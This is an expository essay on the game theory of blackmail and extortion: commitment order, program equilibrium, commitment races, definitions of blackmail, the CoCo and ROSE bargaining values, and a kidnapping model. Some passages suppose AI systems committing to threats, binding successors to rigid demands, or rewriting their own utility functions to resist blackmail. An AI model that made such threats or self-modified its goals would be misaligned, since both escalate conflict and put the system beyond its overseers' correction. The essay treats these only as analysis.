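| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Refuse | 0, 0 |
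| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |

To choose between them, the Baron has to predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him. He avoids an endless regress by assuming that she will recognize whichever tactic he adopts and respond as best she can. Blackmail then gives him the most, so he chooses it, and she pays. Armstrong also writes them as short computer programs that can read each other. The Baron's program tests each tactic against the Countess's program. Her program works out which tactic his has chosen, treats it as fixed, and picks the better of her two options.

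Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a *superior epistemic vantage*. The Baron wins because he can treat how the Countess responds as fixed and choose his tactic accordingly, while she takes his tactic as given. Two agents can't both have this advantage over each other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has it over the person choosing the boxes.

Armstrong points out that it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt the Baron, as long as the Countess is certain to pay. The Baron could add that he will also burn down his own palace and sell his children into slavery. But this depends heavily on her being certain to pay. If the Baron gains 10 when she pays and loses 100 when she refuses, he needs to be about 91% sure that she will pay, so the threat is unprofitable against a Countess who refuses one time in ten.

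Armstrong's original version also claimed that the Countess couldn't escape her position. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the model shows only that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. A different Countess could decide not to pay whatever the Baron did, and leave him to deal with it if his program looped forever trying to predict her. Armstrong replied that he had been describing the conditions under which blackmail works, and that a Countess who treats the Baron's tactic as fixed can't also stop treating it that way.

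With Yudkowsky's correction, the model doesn't show that rational targets pay. It also doesn't show that they are safe, because it leaves out what happens when a Countess who ignores threats meets a Baron who ignores refusals.

### When neither side sees the other commit

Suppose both sides in the standard game must decide whether to commit before learning what the other has done. A threatener that doesn't commit makes no threat, and a target that doesn't commit pays if threatened. Payoffs are listed with the threatener's first.

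| | Target commits to refuse | Target does not commit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threatener commits to punish | −1, −100 | 20, −10 |
| Threatener does not commit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In one equilibrium of this game, the threatener commits and the target pays. Backing off would reduce the threatener's payoff from 20 to 0, and refusing would reduce the target's from −10 to −100. In another equilibrium, the target commits to refuse and the threatener leaves it alone. The threatener would lose 1 by making the threat, and the target would gain nothing by changing its mind.

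The target also loses nothing by switching from refusing to paying, which seriously weakens the case for refusing. A target that would refuse and one that would pay both get 0 if there is no threat, but the refuser loses 90 more if there is one. Game theorists call refusing *weakly dominated* because it is never better than paying and sometimes worse. Even a 1% chance that the threatener has already committed lowers the target's expected payoff from refusing by 0.9 relative to paying. Many game theorists would discard an equilibrium that relies on a weakly dominated strategy, which leaves only the one in which the target pays.

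In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gains 5 if the other driver swerves, even if the other driver didn't know about the commitment. A blackmail target, by contrast, can at best keep what it already has, and can make that more likely only by influencing the threatener.

Refusal could also gradually disappear from a large population. While nobody is making threats, targets that would pay do as well as those that would refuse, so nothing stops them from becoming more common. Once they make up more than one in 21, a threatener can profit by committing to threaten everyone.

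The advice changes if the threatener sees the target's choice before making its own. The target then gets 0 if it commits and −10 if it doesn't, so it gains 10 by committing. If the target instead sees the threatener's choice before choosing, the threatener commits and gets 20.

Forecasting the other side's choice well enough has the same effect as seeing it, which is why refusing works in Mechanical Blackmail, where the threatener forecasts the target. If the target instead correctly foresees that the threatener has committed unconditionally, it does best to pay. In these games it therefore helps to be predictable to an opponent who will adapt, and the player who predicts and adapts can end up worse off.

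### What it is worth to commit first

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) work out when committing early helps. They assume players commit in a fixed order and can never break their commitments. They call a set of commitments an *extortion* if each player's commitment is the best available given those already made. The term covers promises as well as threats.

Committing first can be a mistake if a player can only commit to a fixed action. Somebody who commits to "rock" in rock-paper-scissors will lose to "paper". A *conditional commitment*, which makes the player's action depend on the other player's, is more powerful. Harrenstein and colleagues give the following example, with the row player's payoff listed first.

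| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the column player always does better by choosing left, so the row player chooses top and each gets 2. An unconditional commitment doesn't help the column player. Committing to left still gives 2, and committing to right gives only 1, because the row player will answer with bottom. But the column player can commit to choosing right if the row player chooses top, and left otherwise. The row player then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3. As in blackmail, carrying out the threat would hurt both players.

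Harrenstein and colleagues prove that committing first never hurts in two-player games where both sides can make conditional commitments. In the standard game, each side does better by committing first. The threatener gets 20 if it commits first and 0 if it commits second, while the target gets 0 if it commits first and −10 if it commits second. In either order, the threatener doesn't punish the target, because the side that commits second adapts to the first side's commitment. The loss of 100 occurs only when both sides act as if they were first.

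A third player can remove the advantage. In another of their examples, two allies with identical preferences face a rival with different ones. If the ally in the weaker position commits first, the rival can force an outcome that gives her 2 and each ally 1. If the stronger ally commits first and the weaker one last, each ally gets 2 and the rival gets 1.

Armstrong's Countess has a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who can announce that he will shoot the Baron for blackmailing her or revealing the affair, and will otherwise leave him alone. If the Archduke has the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron has over the Countess, the Baron keeps quiet and she doesn't have to commit to anything. But this only shifts the contest over who commits first to the Archduke and the Baron, because the Baron could have committed to ignoring threats from archdukes.

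Harrenstein and colleagues assume that circumstances decide the order in which the players commit, but leave open how. Their theorem explains why the mayor and the crime boss would each like to see the hypnotist first, but it doesn't predict which of them will.

### Commitments that respond to each other

The two sides could avoid some clashes if their commitments depended on each other, but such commitments can be contradictory. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other. Computer programs can have a similar problem. If the threatener's program and the target's program each run the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

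Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, avoids this by having programs compare their texts instead of running each other. Two people facing a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that will choose for them, and each program can read the other. Suppose both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one person submits a different program, the other program defects and the person who switched ends up worse off, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls a pair of programs like this a *program equilibrium*.

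Kalai and colleagues use a more general version of this idea, in which each side's commitment depends on the other side's commitment, not on the action that results from it. For example, an advertisement promising to match a competitor's *printed* price is well defined, even if the competitor has printed the same promise. In another example, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers, or a tough one, who is always aggressive. If both hire flexible lawyers, they get a cooperative settlement, and neither gains by switching to a tough one.

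Tennenholtz proves that programs can stabilize any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its *security level*, the most it could get if everyone else were trying to minimize its payoff. Kalai and colleagues prove a fuller version for two players, which includes outcomes that the players reach by randomizing together. They also let each player decline to commit.

This isn't all good news for targets, as the Baron and the Countess show. If she is determined not to pay, the Baron can get 0 by keeping quiet. If he is determined to reveal the affair, she can do no better than −100. Their security levels are therefore 0 and −100, which leaves room for very different equilibria:

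- The matching programs make no payment and keep the affair secret, and each gets 0. If the Baron submits anything else, the Countess's program refuses to pay, so he can't gain by switching.
- The Countess's program pays and the Baron's stays silent. If she submits anything else, his program reveals the affair and she loses 100.
- Her program always pays, but his reveals the affair one time in ten anyway. She loses 20 on average and he breaks even, yet neither can gain by switching.

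When the players can read each other's programs, the Countess can therefore be safe, but extortion is equally stable. The theorems don't predict which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether their programs will match.

Matching exact texts is also fragile, because a one-character difference can cause conflict. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The chance of cooperating stops the programs from simulating each other forever. The program resembles tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

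This makes cooperation easier when both sides want the same improvement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes such cases from bargaining problems, in which each side prefers a different efficient outcome. Blackmail is a bargaining problem, since the threatener prefers payment and the target prefers to be left alone. DiGiovanni also points out that using these programs doesn't require FDT, because an agent that follows causal decision theory has reason to submit one if the other program will read it and respond.

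### Racing to commit

If committing first is valuable, agents may commit before thinking carefully about what they are committing to. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes this danger for agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care whether somebody deliberately created their situation. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. When two such agents meet, each wants the other to adapt.

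Kokotajlo argues that an agent adapts only to commitments it has learned about before making its own choice, so being first depends on what the other side knows when it chooses, not on clock time. The crime boss's video works only if the mayor watches it before he sees the hypnotist. If the mayor leaves it unopened and keeps his appointment, his commitment is as firm as if he had gone a month earlier. But the boss has also committed, so the mayor loses 100.

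An agent can also weaken its position just by thinking. If it concludes that its opponent has probably committed, it has a reason to give in, and an opponent who expects this has a reason to commit. The agent may therefore prefer to commit before it thinks further. Kokotajlo observes that such agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing a little earlier than the others.

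Hasty commitments can be foolish. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was fortunate that she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, but was later glad that he had not been able to commit to anything.

His main example is the war, mentioned earlier, between two artificial agents that have committed to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, while the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. These two standard mathematical accounts of a fair bargain sometimes give different divisions, so each agent believes it is only defending itself.

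The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example, in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If commitments take time to verify, both systems may commit before either learns that the other has, and their demands add up to 120%.

An escape clause could prevent a clash, but both systems have a reason to leave it out. If one system demands 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, the other has an incentive to demand more and wait for it to back down. A compulsory delay before commitments become binding has a similar weakness, because each side may hope that the other will withdraw. The Center prefers safe Pareto improvements, which make a clash less harmful without deciding who should give way.

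A driver in the game of chicken can also put on a blindfold, so that an opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. This works if the opponent knows about the blindfold and cares about the consequences. Otherwise, the blindfolded driver has lost the chance to swerve in time.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that unbreakable commitments may be much easier for software to make, and that retaliation or a bad reputation may matter less to it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and he doesn't establish how often agents would race in practice. But his argument shows that being able to make credible commitments is not enough to prevent conflict, and can cause it.

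### Updateless agents on both sides

An updateless target seems to have no need to race, since hearing about a threat doesn't change its answer, however early the threatener committed.

Readers of *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether it matters who commits first. One thought that whoever commits first wins, because once the Countess learns that the Baron has bound himself, she gains nothing by binding herself as well. Another replied that there is no "first". An agent's code already determines what it will do in every situation, so committing can only reveal what the agent was already going to do. A third recommended that anyone who wishes they had committed to an action earlier should just take it. If the Countess follows this rule, a Baron who can read her code will know it and won't threaten her.

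But the Baron can follow the same rule. If he wishes he had committed to exposing every Countess who refuses, he can act as though he had. A Countess who reads his code will then see that he will expose her if she refuses. Under the rule, both of them should stand firm, so it can't determine which of them should give way.

DiGiovanni argues that being updateless prevents some clumsy mistakes, such as fighting over a compromise that an agent had never considered. But if two updateless agents both refuse to let their demands depend on what they learn about the other's, they are still playing a simultaneous game of chicken. Each will stand firm if it thought beforehand that the other would probably give way. DiGiovanni asks why an agent that refuses to respond to its opponent's policy should expect the opponent to respond to its own.

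The standard game shows how this can go wrong without either side miscalculating. Suppose the target thinks that only 5% of threateners commit regardless of its policy, and that the rest threaten only targets that would pay. The target then loses 5 on average if its policy is to refuse and 10 if its policy is to pay, so it refuses. Suppose the threatener thinks that 60% of targets will refuse whatever it does. If it threatens everyone without looking at their policies, it gains 20 from each of the four targets in ten that pay and loses 1 on each of the six that refuse. Its average gain is 7.4, so it commits. When the two meet, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 1.

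The threatener could examine each target and spare the refusers, which would raise its average to 8. But if targets knew it did this, they would all have a reason to refuse, and it would earn nothing. It does better to forgo the extra 0.6 and threaten targets without examining them, which removes that reason to refuse. If most threateners reason this way, the target's estimate of 5% is far too low. The target could correct the estimate by studying threateners, but if it starts paying when it finds that many are committed, it gives them a reason to commit.

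Yudkowsky has objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information, arguing that they simply use it only in ways their earlier selves would have endorsed. This is right, but an agent still has to decide which information may affect its actions, using the beliefs it starts with. An agent that commits after three seconds of thought may learn a great deal afterwards and still be stuck with a bad policy.

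DiGiovanni doubts that two sophisticated agents would reason alike and so reach compatible decisions, as defenders of FDT might hope. Agents that accept the same decision theory can still differ in how they model the situation, what evidence they notice and what shortcuts they take. Even identical reasoning might not be enough in blackmail, because the agents would also have to work out whether the threatener or the target should yield.

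Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. Under his ultimatum rule, a responder accepts unfair offers just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, which gives proposers no reason to commit earlier. But the rule doesn't protect the responder from a proposer that committed because it expected most responders to give in. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has written that he has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory.

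*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, ran into a similar difficulty. It originally argued that an agent could resist an opponent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the opponent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author no longer thinks the proposal makes races easy to avoid, but still thinks it might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

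DiGiovanni nevertheless expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more kinds of opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The objection that threateners can commit too is strongest when they lose very little by carrying out a threat, because committing without first checking how the target will respond can then be worthwhile even if most targets refuse.

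## Which demands count as blackmail

An agent that commits to refusing blackmail, however early, still has to recognize it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an artificial agent that rewrites its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would be enormously bad for it, and convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. They don't explain how the agent tells blackmail from other demands. If its definition is too wide, it will refuse ordinary purchases such as coffee, because a barista also withholds something it wants until it pays. If the definition is too narrow, blackmailers will recast their threats as offers, just as a thief can offer to sell a bicycle back to its owner in much the same words a bicycle shop would use.

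The usual definition, which asks whether the threatener has any reason to carry out the threat except to influence the target, is easy to apply to the standard game. Other cases are harder:

- A barista won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays.
- A shopkeeper who normally sells water for $2 asks a desperate traveler for $50.
- A photographer has a compromising picture that no newspaper would buy, and offers to keep it private for $1,000.
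- A builder plans a road through a house worth $200,000 to its owner, because the direct route saves $50,000, and offers to go around for a fee.

### Worse off than what?

Someone making a threat proposes to make the target worse off if it refuses, while someone making an offer proposes to make it better off if it accepts. Both definitions need a *baseline*, a situation to compare the outcome with. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, notes that most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has relied on a baseline.

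Nozick distinguished two baselines, as Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*. The *expected* baseline is what would normally happen, and the *moral* baseline is what ought to happen. They usually agree. People don't normally get free coffee and have no right to it, so a barista who sells coffee is making an offer on either baseline.

The road case is different because the same proposal can be an offer on one baseline and a threat on the other. If the builder was going to demolish the house anyway, a chance to pay for a detour is better than what the owner expected, so it is an offer on the expected baseline. But if the builder has no right to demolish the house, the owner is paying for something the builder already owed them, so it is a threat on the moral baseline.

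In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat or own the slave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes this a threat. Critics object that the recipient's preferences shouldn't settle the matter.

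"Threat" is surely the right word if the question is whether the owner is doing wrong, but it is a poor guide to whether refusing would help. If the slave refuses, the owner will beat him as on any other morning. The owner didn't start the beatings to extract anything, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't stop them. A policy of refusing blackmail works by deterrence, so its baseline must be what the other side would otherwise do, however wrong that may be.

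The expected baseline also has a problem, because expectations change. If the traveler expected to pay $2, a demand for $50 looks like a threat to withhold the water. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which on a simple reading is the situation without the person making the proposal. Without the shopkeeper the traveler would have no water, so the demand for $50 is an offer. Without a protection racketeer a shop would be safe, so the racketeer's demand is a threat. But suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning child only for $1,000. Without the passer-by the child would drown, so this is also an offer, although many people would call it blackmail.

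According to *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that which one to use depends on what is at issue. This seems sensible, because a court deciding whether a contract is valid has little reason to use the same baseline as the target of a threat deciding whether refusal will deter anyone.

### The legal puzzle

Everyday blackmail is an awkward case for the moral baseline. The photographer may be free to publish the picture, and people are generally free to ask one another for money, yet asking for money in return for not publishing is a crime. If publication would violate none of the target's rights, a photographer who agrees to stay silent leaves the target better off than the moral baseline requires, so the proposal would count as an offer rather than a threat.

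The libertarians Walter Block and David Gordon argue, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that blackmail violates no rights and is the offer of a commercial trade. Other philosophers add a condition to the moral baseline. Kiener describes a view on which a proposal can be illegitimate because it ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand, as when someone threatens to report a crime unless the criminal enrolls in a clinical trial. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) discusses a related account by James Shaw, in which the blackmailer tries to take over a decision that belongs to the target. The philosopher Michael Clark denies that blackmail is paradoxical, because many crimes consist of acts that are each permissible alone.

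A target can decide whether to refuse without resolving this debate. The photographer has no use for the picture except to sell silence, so a target known never to pay would have nothing to fear. If a newspaper has offered $1,500 for the picture and the photographer asks the target for $2,000, most people would still call the demand blackmail. But refusing would no longer deter the photographer, who would sell the picture to the newspaper instead. Whether publication is lawful matters to the target's decision only if it changes what the photographer would do.

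### If the target ignored such demands

Yudkowsky suggested a test along these lines in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013). A demand is blackmail if the blackmailer wouldn't make it in a world where the target ignored such threats. More generally, the target can use as a baseline what the other side would do if it thought the target didn't respond to incentives. The photographer would keep quiet, so the demand for $1,000 is blackmail. The builder would demolish the house, so the proposed detour is an offer. The barista wouldn't make coffee for someone who never paid, so selling it is also an offer.

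Under this test, the same demand can be blackmail from one person and trade from another. A kind passer-by who thought nobody would pay would rescue the drowning child anyway, so their demand for $1,000 is blackmail. An indifferent passer-by would walk on, so their demand is trade. The test is perverse as a moral judgment, because the kinder person gets the worse label, but it is sound advice about when to refuse, because only the kind passer-by would rescue the child without being paid.

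It also gives threateners a reason to become crueler. A threatener that learned to enjoy hurting people would hurt them even if it couldn't demand payment, so its threats would count as offers. As with Samin's deliberately sent boulders, the target can apply the test to the threatener's earlier decision to change, but only if it knows how the threatener came to enjoy hurting people.

Another difficulty is that the test's answer can depend on which incentives we assume the target ignores. In the desperate traveler's case, if the shopkeeper thought the traveler would ignore every price, there would be no sale, so the demand for $50 is an offer. If the shopkeeper thought the traveler would ignore only prices above $2, the water would cost $2, so the same demand is blackmail.

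Armstrong's car example raises a similar problem. A seller has agreed to make a car for £100 under a contract that doesn't specify the color. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. The buyer much prefers black, so the seller commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. This looks like blackmail, because the seller would use black paint if the buyer were a rock. Armstrong then considered an automated rock that always answers such threats by offering £10. The seller would threaten this rock, even though its behavior is completely fixed.

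### Harm done only to influence the target

The usual definition is based on motive instead. A demand is blackmail if the threatener would do the harm only to influence the target. This correctly excludes people whose ordinary activities bother someone. *Notes to Coercion* mentions an account of coercion that has trouble with such cases. On that account, if Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change it for a fee, the offer is coercive. On the motive test, it isn't blackmail as long as Smith watches television for pleasure.

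But the motive test also needs a baseline to determine what counts as harm. Suppose the barista has already poured the coffee and would throw it away rather than give it to someone who won't pay. The barista gains nothing by throwing it away except that future customers learn they have to pay. If withholding the coffee counts as harm, then by the motive test the barista is blackmailing the customer.

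| Demand | Expected baseline | Moral baseline | Target ignores such demands | Harm only to influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for coffee | Offer | Offer | Offer, if the coffee isn't made yet | Offer, unless withholding is harm |
| $50 for water | Threat, if $2 was normal | Offer, unless the traveler has a right to a lower price | Depends which prices the traveler ignores | Offer, unless withholding is harm |
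| $1,000 for silence | Threat | Offer, if publishing is permissible | Threat | Threat |
| A fee for moving the road | Offer | Threat | Offer | Offer |

Armstrong also wrote a comic story about the Countess and the Baron, the lovers from *The Blackmail Equation*, in which plausible definitions of blackmail keep failing. It begins with a clear case of blackmail, in which the Baron gives their love letters to an acolyte, who will publish them unless the Countess hands over a priceless vase. Publication would embarrass them both, so the plan makes sense only as a way to influence her. He would gain if it worked, and she would much rather he couldn't do it. These features look like a good definition of blackmail.

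The Countess then acquires a left winged sandal, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right one in a shop and rushes to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no other use for it, and she would rather he stayed away so that she could buy it herself. This fits the definition of blackmail, although it looks more like ordinary speculation.

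The story then varies the details. The Baron already owns the sandal and cancels its donation to charity. When a puppy chews it up, he has the god Hephaestus make another, which leaves Hephaestus too busy to make one for the Countess. The Baron has now spent 19.98 pieces of silver, and he orders the acolyte to kill the Baron's prize kangaroo if the sandal doesn't sell for at least 20. He would still profit at 19.99, so this commitment also makes sense only as a way to influence the Countess. Finally, he considers giving her the sandal but decides not to. If that decision counts as blackmail, so does almost any decision to sell something instead of giving it away.

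Richard Kennaway replied to Armstrong that the difference between a threat and an offer is simple. A threat leaves the target worse off whether it complies or refuses, but a buyer who declines an offer is no worse off than before. Armstrong answered that a seller who commits to rejecting low prices does make the buyer worse off than if the seller had made no such commitment. He imagined a civilization that will die unless it buys a bauble from a seller who has committed to rejecting any price below 99.9% of everything the civilization is worth.

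Vladimir Nesov, who also works on decision theory, doubted that blackmail was a basic category. People naturally compare a demand with a default in which the other side does nothing. Nesov pointed out that this default is no longer possible once the demand has arrived, so it isn't obvious why it should matter. But without the default, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, and not blowing up someone's car counts as charity. He suggested that "blackmail" is how it feels when the mind decides not to cooperate, using reasoning it can't examine. "Don't give in to blackmail" would then be nearly empty advice, because the hard part would be deciding what to call blackmail. He later welcomed a more specific version of this idea, in which calling something blackmail is how it feels to turn down an unfair offer in the ultimatum game.

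### Fair shares instead of a definition

An agent that thinks of blackmail as an unfair offer can ask what its fair share is instead of defining blackmail. Oscar Cunningham applied this approach to the Baron's letters in the same discussion. If the starting point is exposure, which would cost each of them 100, then keeping the affair secret is worth 100 to each, so they have 200 to divide. The natural division is 100 each, which they get if the Baron destroys the letters and asks for nothing. If he demands 10, he is asking for 110 of the 200, and a Countess who insists on her fair share turns him down. The same approach covers honest trade. If an object is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to a buyer, a sale creates £991 for them to share, and the buyer can accept a reasonable price.

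Cunningham's division is natural because it leaves the Countess and the Baron where they would have been without the letters. Dividing the gains equally can give a very different answer. If exposure would cost the Countess 1,000 and the Baron 1, avoiding it gains them 1,001 in total, and she would have to pay him 499.5 for each to get half.

That payment is exactly what a standard theory of bargaining recommends. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for bargainers who each know what they will get if talks fail. When they can pay each other money, it gives each side its fallback payoff plus half of whatever an agreement adds. Let *T* be the total they can get by cooperating, and let *a* and *b* be their fallback payoffs. The first side then gets

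(*T* + *a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

In 1953 Nash extended the theory by letting each side choose its fallback before the talks and commit to carrying it out if the talks fail. Under the formula, lowering the other side's fallback payoff by $1 is worth exactly as much as raising one's own by $1, so each side chooses the fallback that maximizes its own payoff minus the other side's. The Baron's fallback would make him lose 1 and the Countess lose 1,000, so he gets (0 − 1 + 1,000) ÷ 2, or 499.5.

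The *CoCo value*, short for "cooperative-competitive", leads to the same result. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai developed it to divide the gains in any game between two players who can pay each other. The players do whatever produces the largest total, then adjust their shares according to how they would do in a contest to come out as far ahead of the other as possible. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, points out that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If one player gains an option that is worth nothing to them but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500 for not using it. Nobody has to carry out the harm, because the contest is only a way to calculate the shares.

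Diffractor traces the problem to the CoCo value's assumption that having more options never hurts a player. The game of chicken shows why this is doubtful. A sensible opponent swerves for a car that has never had a steering wheel, but if the driver gains the ability to steer, the opponent can demand that the driver sometimes swerve too.

One remedy is to allow only fallbacks that each side would choose if talks failed. In the standard game, the threatener would drop the matter, so the target owes nothing. The builder, however, would demolish the house, so the owner still has to pay for the detour. This works for both cases, but many games have several such fallbacks. In chicken, each driver would prefer the one in which the other swerves. A reader also objected that an agent choosing its policy as a whole might have good reason to go straight whenever talks fail, so nobody can dismiss its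 threat as one it would never carry out.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". A coin toss decides which side goes first. That side chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best for both together, instead of the way that is best for itself. It therefore has to take seriously what the other side would do for its own benefit, but not what it might do out of spite. Write *S* for the most that the first side can gain by going first in this way, and *R* for the most that the other side can gain by doing so. The first side's ROSE value is

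(*T* + *S* − *R*) ÷ 2.

The calculation is easy when one side can act and the other can only pay. The payer then hands over just enough to compensate the other side for what it gives up. The table shows what a homeowner would pay under each method, in thousands of dollars, to someone who could otherwise leave the house alone and gain nothing.

| What the other side could do instead | Payment under CoCo | Payment under ROSE |
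| --- | --- | --- |
| Build through the house, gaining 50 and costing the owner 200 | 125 | 50 |
| Build through the house, or do 1,000 of harm for no gain | 500 | 50 |
| Do 100 of harm at a cost of 1 | 49.5 | 0 |

Under ROSE, the builder gets compensation for the longer route, but the power to do pointless harm is worth nothing. Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only solution for such one-sided cases that meets five conditions: each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself, no available gains are wasted, duplicate options make no difference, the side that can act never loses by having more options, and its ability to harm the other side without losing anything itself has no effect on the result.

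This can be hard on honest sellers. A reader described a baker who has already made some bread and can only give it to a customer or throw it away. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so under ROSE the customer pays about one cent, which doesn't cover the ingredients. The barista with the poured coffee is in the same position. Both sellers could avoid this by agreeing on a price before doing the work. If a trade requires both sides to agree on a price, ROSE gives a price halfway between what the goods are worth to each. For a coffee that costs $1 to make and is worth $5 to the customer, that would be $3.

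A seller who holds out for a price tells the buyer they will get nothing unless they pay, and a blackmailer's demand can take the same conditional form. Suppose a threatener can install a device that does 100 of harm unless the target hands over 10. If the threatener goes first and installs it, they can extract 10, because the target's best response is to hand it over. If the target goes first, the target can extract nothing. The total available is 0, so the threatener's ROSE value is (0 + 10 − 0) ÷ 2, or 5.

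The threatener's value would still be 5 if the device did 1,000 of harm. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener under ROSE, but in proportion to what the threatener gains from them, not how much they hurt. This improvement is limited because a greater harm can support a greater demand. With the same device and a demand of 90 instead of 10, the threatener's value would be 45. ROSE therefore removes the reward for being able to do harm, but not the reward for having a device that will do it automatically unless the target pays, and committed blackmail is a threat of the second kind. Diffractor has since reported another solution that provably avoids the problem, though much of it remained to be worked out.

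### Refusing without an agreed baseline

The photographer's target can refuse to pay even if the photographer insists that selling silence is honest business. The refusal will deter the photographer as long as the photographer can predict it and publishing brings no other benefit. Here the target needs to know what the photographer would do if nobody paid, but the two don't have to agree on what counts as blackmail.

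Agreement on what counts as blackmail matters more when each side needs something from the other. During a firefighters' strike, the union and the city may each accuse the other of endangering the public. The firefighters might go back to work for their old pay if the union knew that the city would ignore strikes, and the city might pay them more if it knew that they would ignore low offers. Each side is holding out only to influence the other, so each can call the other a blackmailer under the tests that Yudkowsky and others favor. The strike never ends if both sides refuse on principle to give in to blackmail.

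A shared idea of fairness could end disagreement over which demands count as blackmail, and the ROSE bargaining solution makes that idea depend less on the baseline. In many bargaining problems, the ROSE outcome stays the same even if a breakdown becomes far worse for one side. What happens after a breakdown matters only if it limits how much one side can ask for before the other walks away. But if the parties can't compensate each other with money, there may be several ROSE outcomes, and they have to bargain over which to choose. They also have to agree to use ROSE. If their ideas of fairness differ, accepting unfair offers with some probability can reduce the losses from breakdowns, but it doesn't determine what is fair.

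An agent that can't tell whether a demand is blackmail has to estimate how often refusing such demands would prevent them. In the standard game, refusing is better than paying only if it prevents more than nine in ten of these demands, the same threshold as for a target that binds itself. If many of the demands come from people like the builder, who would do the harm anyway, paying is better.

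## What kidnapping and ransomware show about refusing to pay

A policy of refusing to pay prevents more demands from some people than from others. Kidnapping and ransomware (software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand money) are useful test cases because governments have pledged not to pay and have forbidden others to pay, and there is some record of what happened next.

### A kidnapper and a family

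Selten's *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976) models a ransom negotiation. A kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and how much to demand. The family makes an offer, which can be lower than the demand, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. Afterwards, the police may catch the kidnapper, and if the hostage was released, the family gets its money back.

Killing the hostage never benefits the kidnapper, who would lose the ransom and risk a harsher punishment. If the kidnapper were sure to act rationally, the family could safely offer nothing. Selten therefore adds a chance that a low offer provokes the kidnapper into killing the hostage anyway. This chance is zero if the family offers the full demand, and rises steadily to a maximum of *a* if it offers nothing. Let *W* be the family's loss if the hostage dies, and *q* the chance that the police catch the kidnapper.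 As Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) explain in *Kidnapping model*, the best demand for the kidnapper is

*a* ÷ (1 + *a*) × *W* ÷ (1 − *q*),

which is the most that the family will pay in full.

Suppose that *W* is 900, *a* is 50% and *q* is 25%, and the kidnapper demands 400. If the family pays in full, it loses 300 on average, because it recovers the ransom a quarter of the time. It would lose about 338 on average by offering 200 and 450 by offering nothing, so it pays the whole 400. The kidnapper takes in 300 on average and has a 25% chance of arrest, so kidnapping is worthwhile for anyone who would lose less than 1,200 by being arrested.

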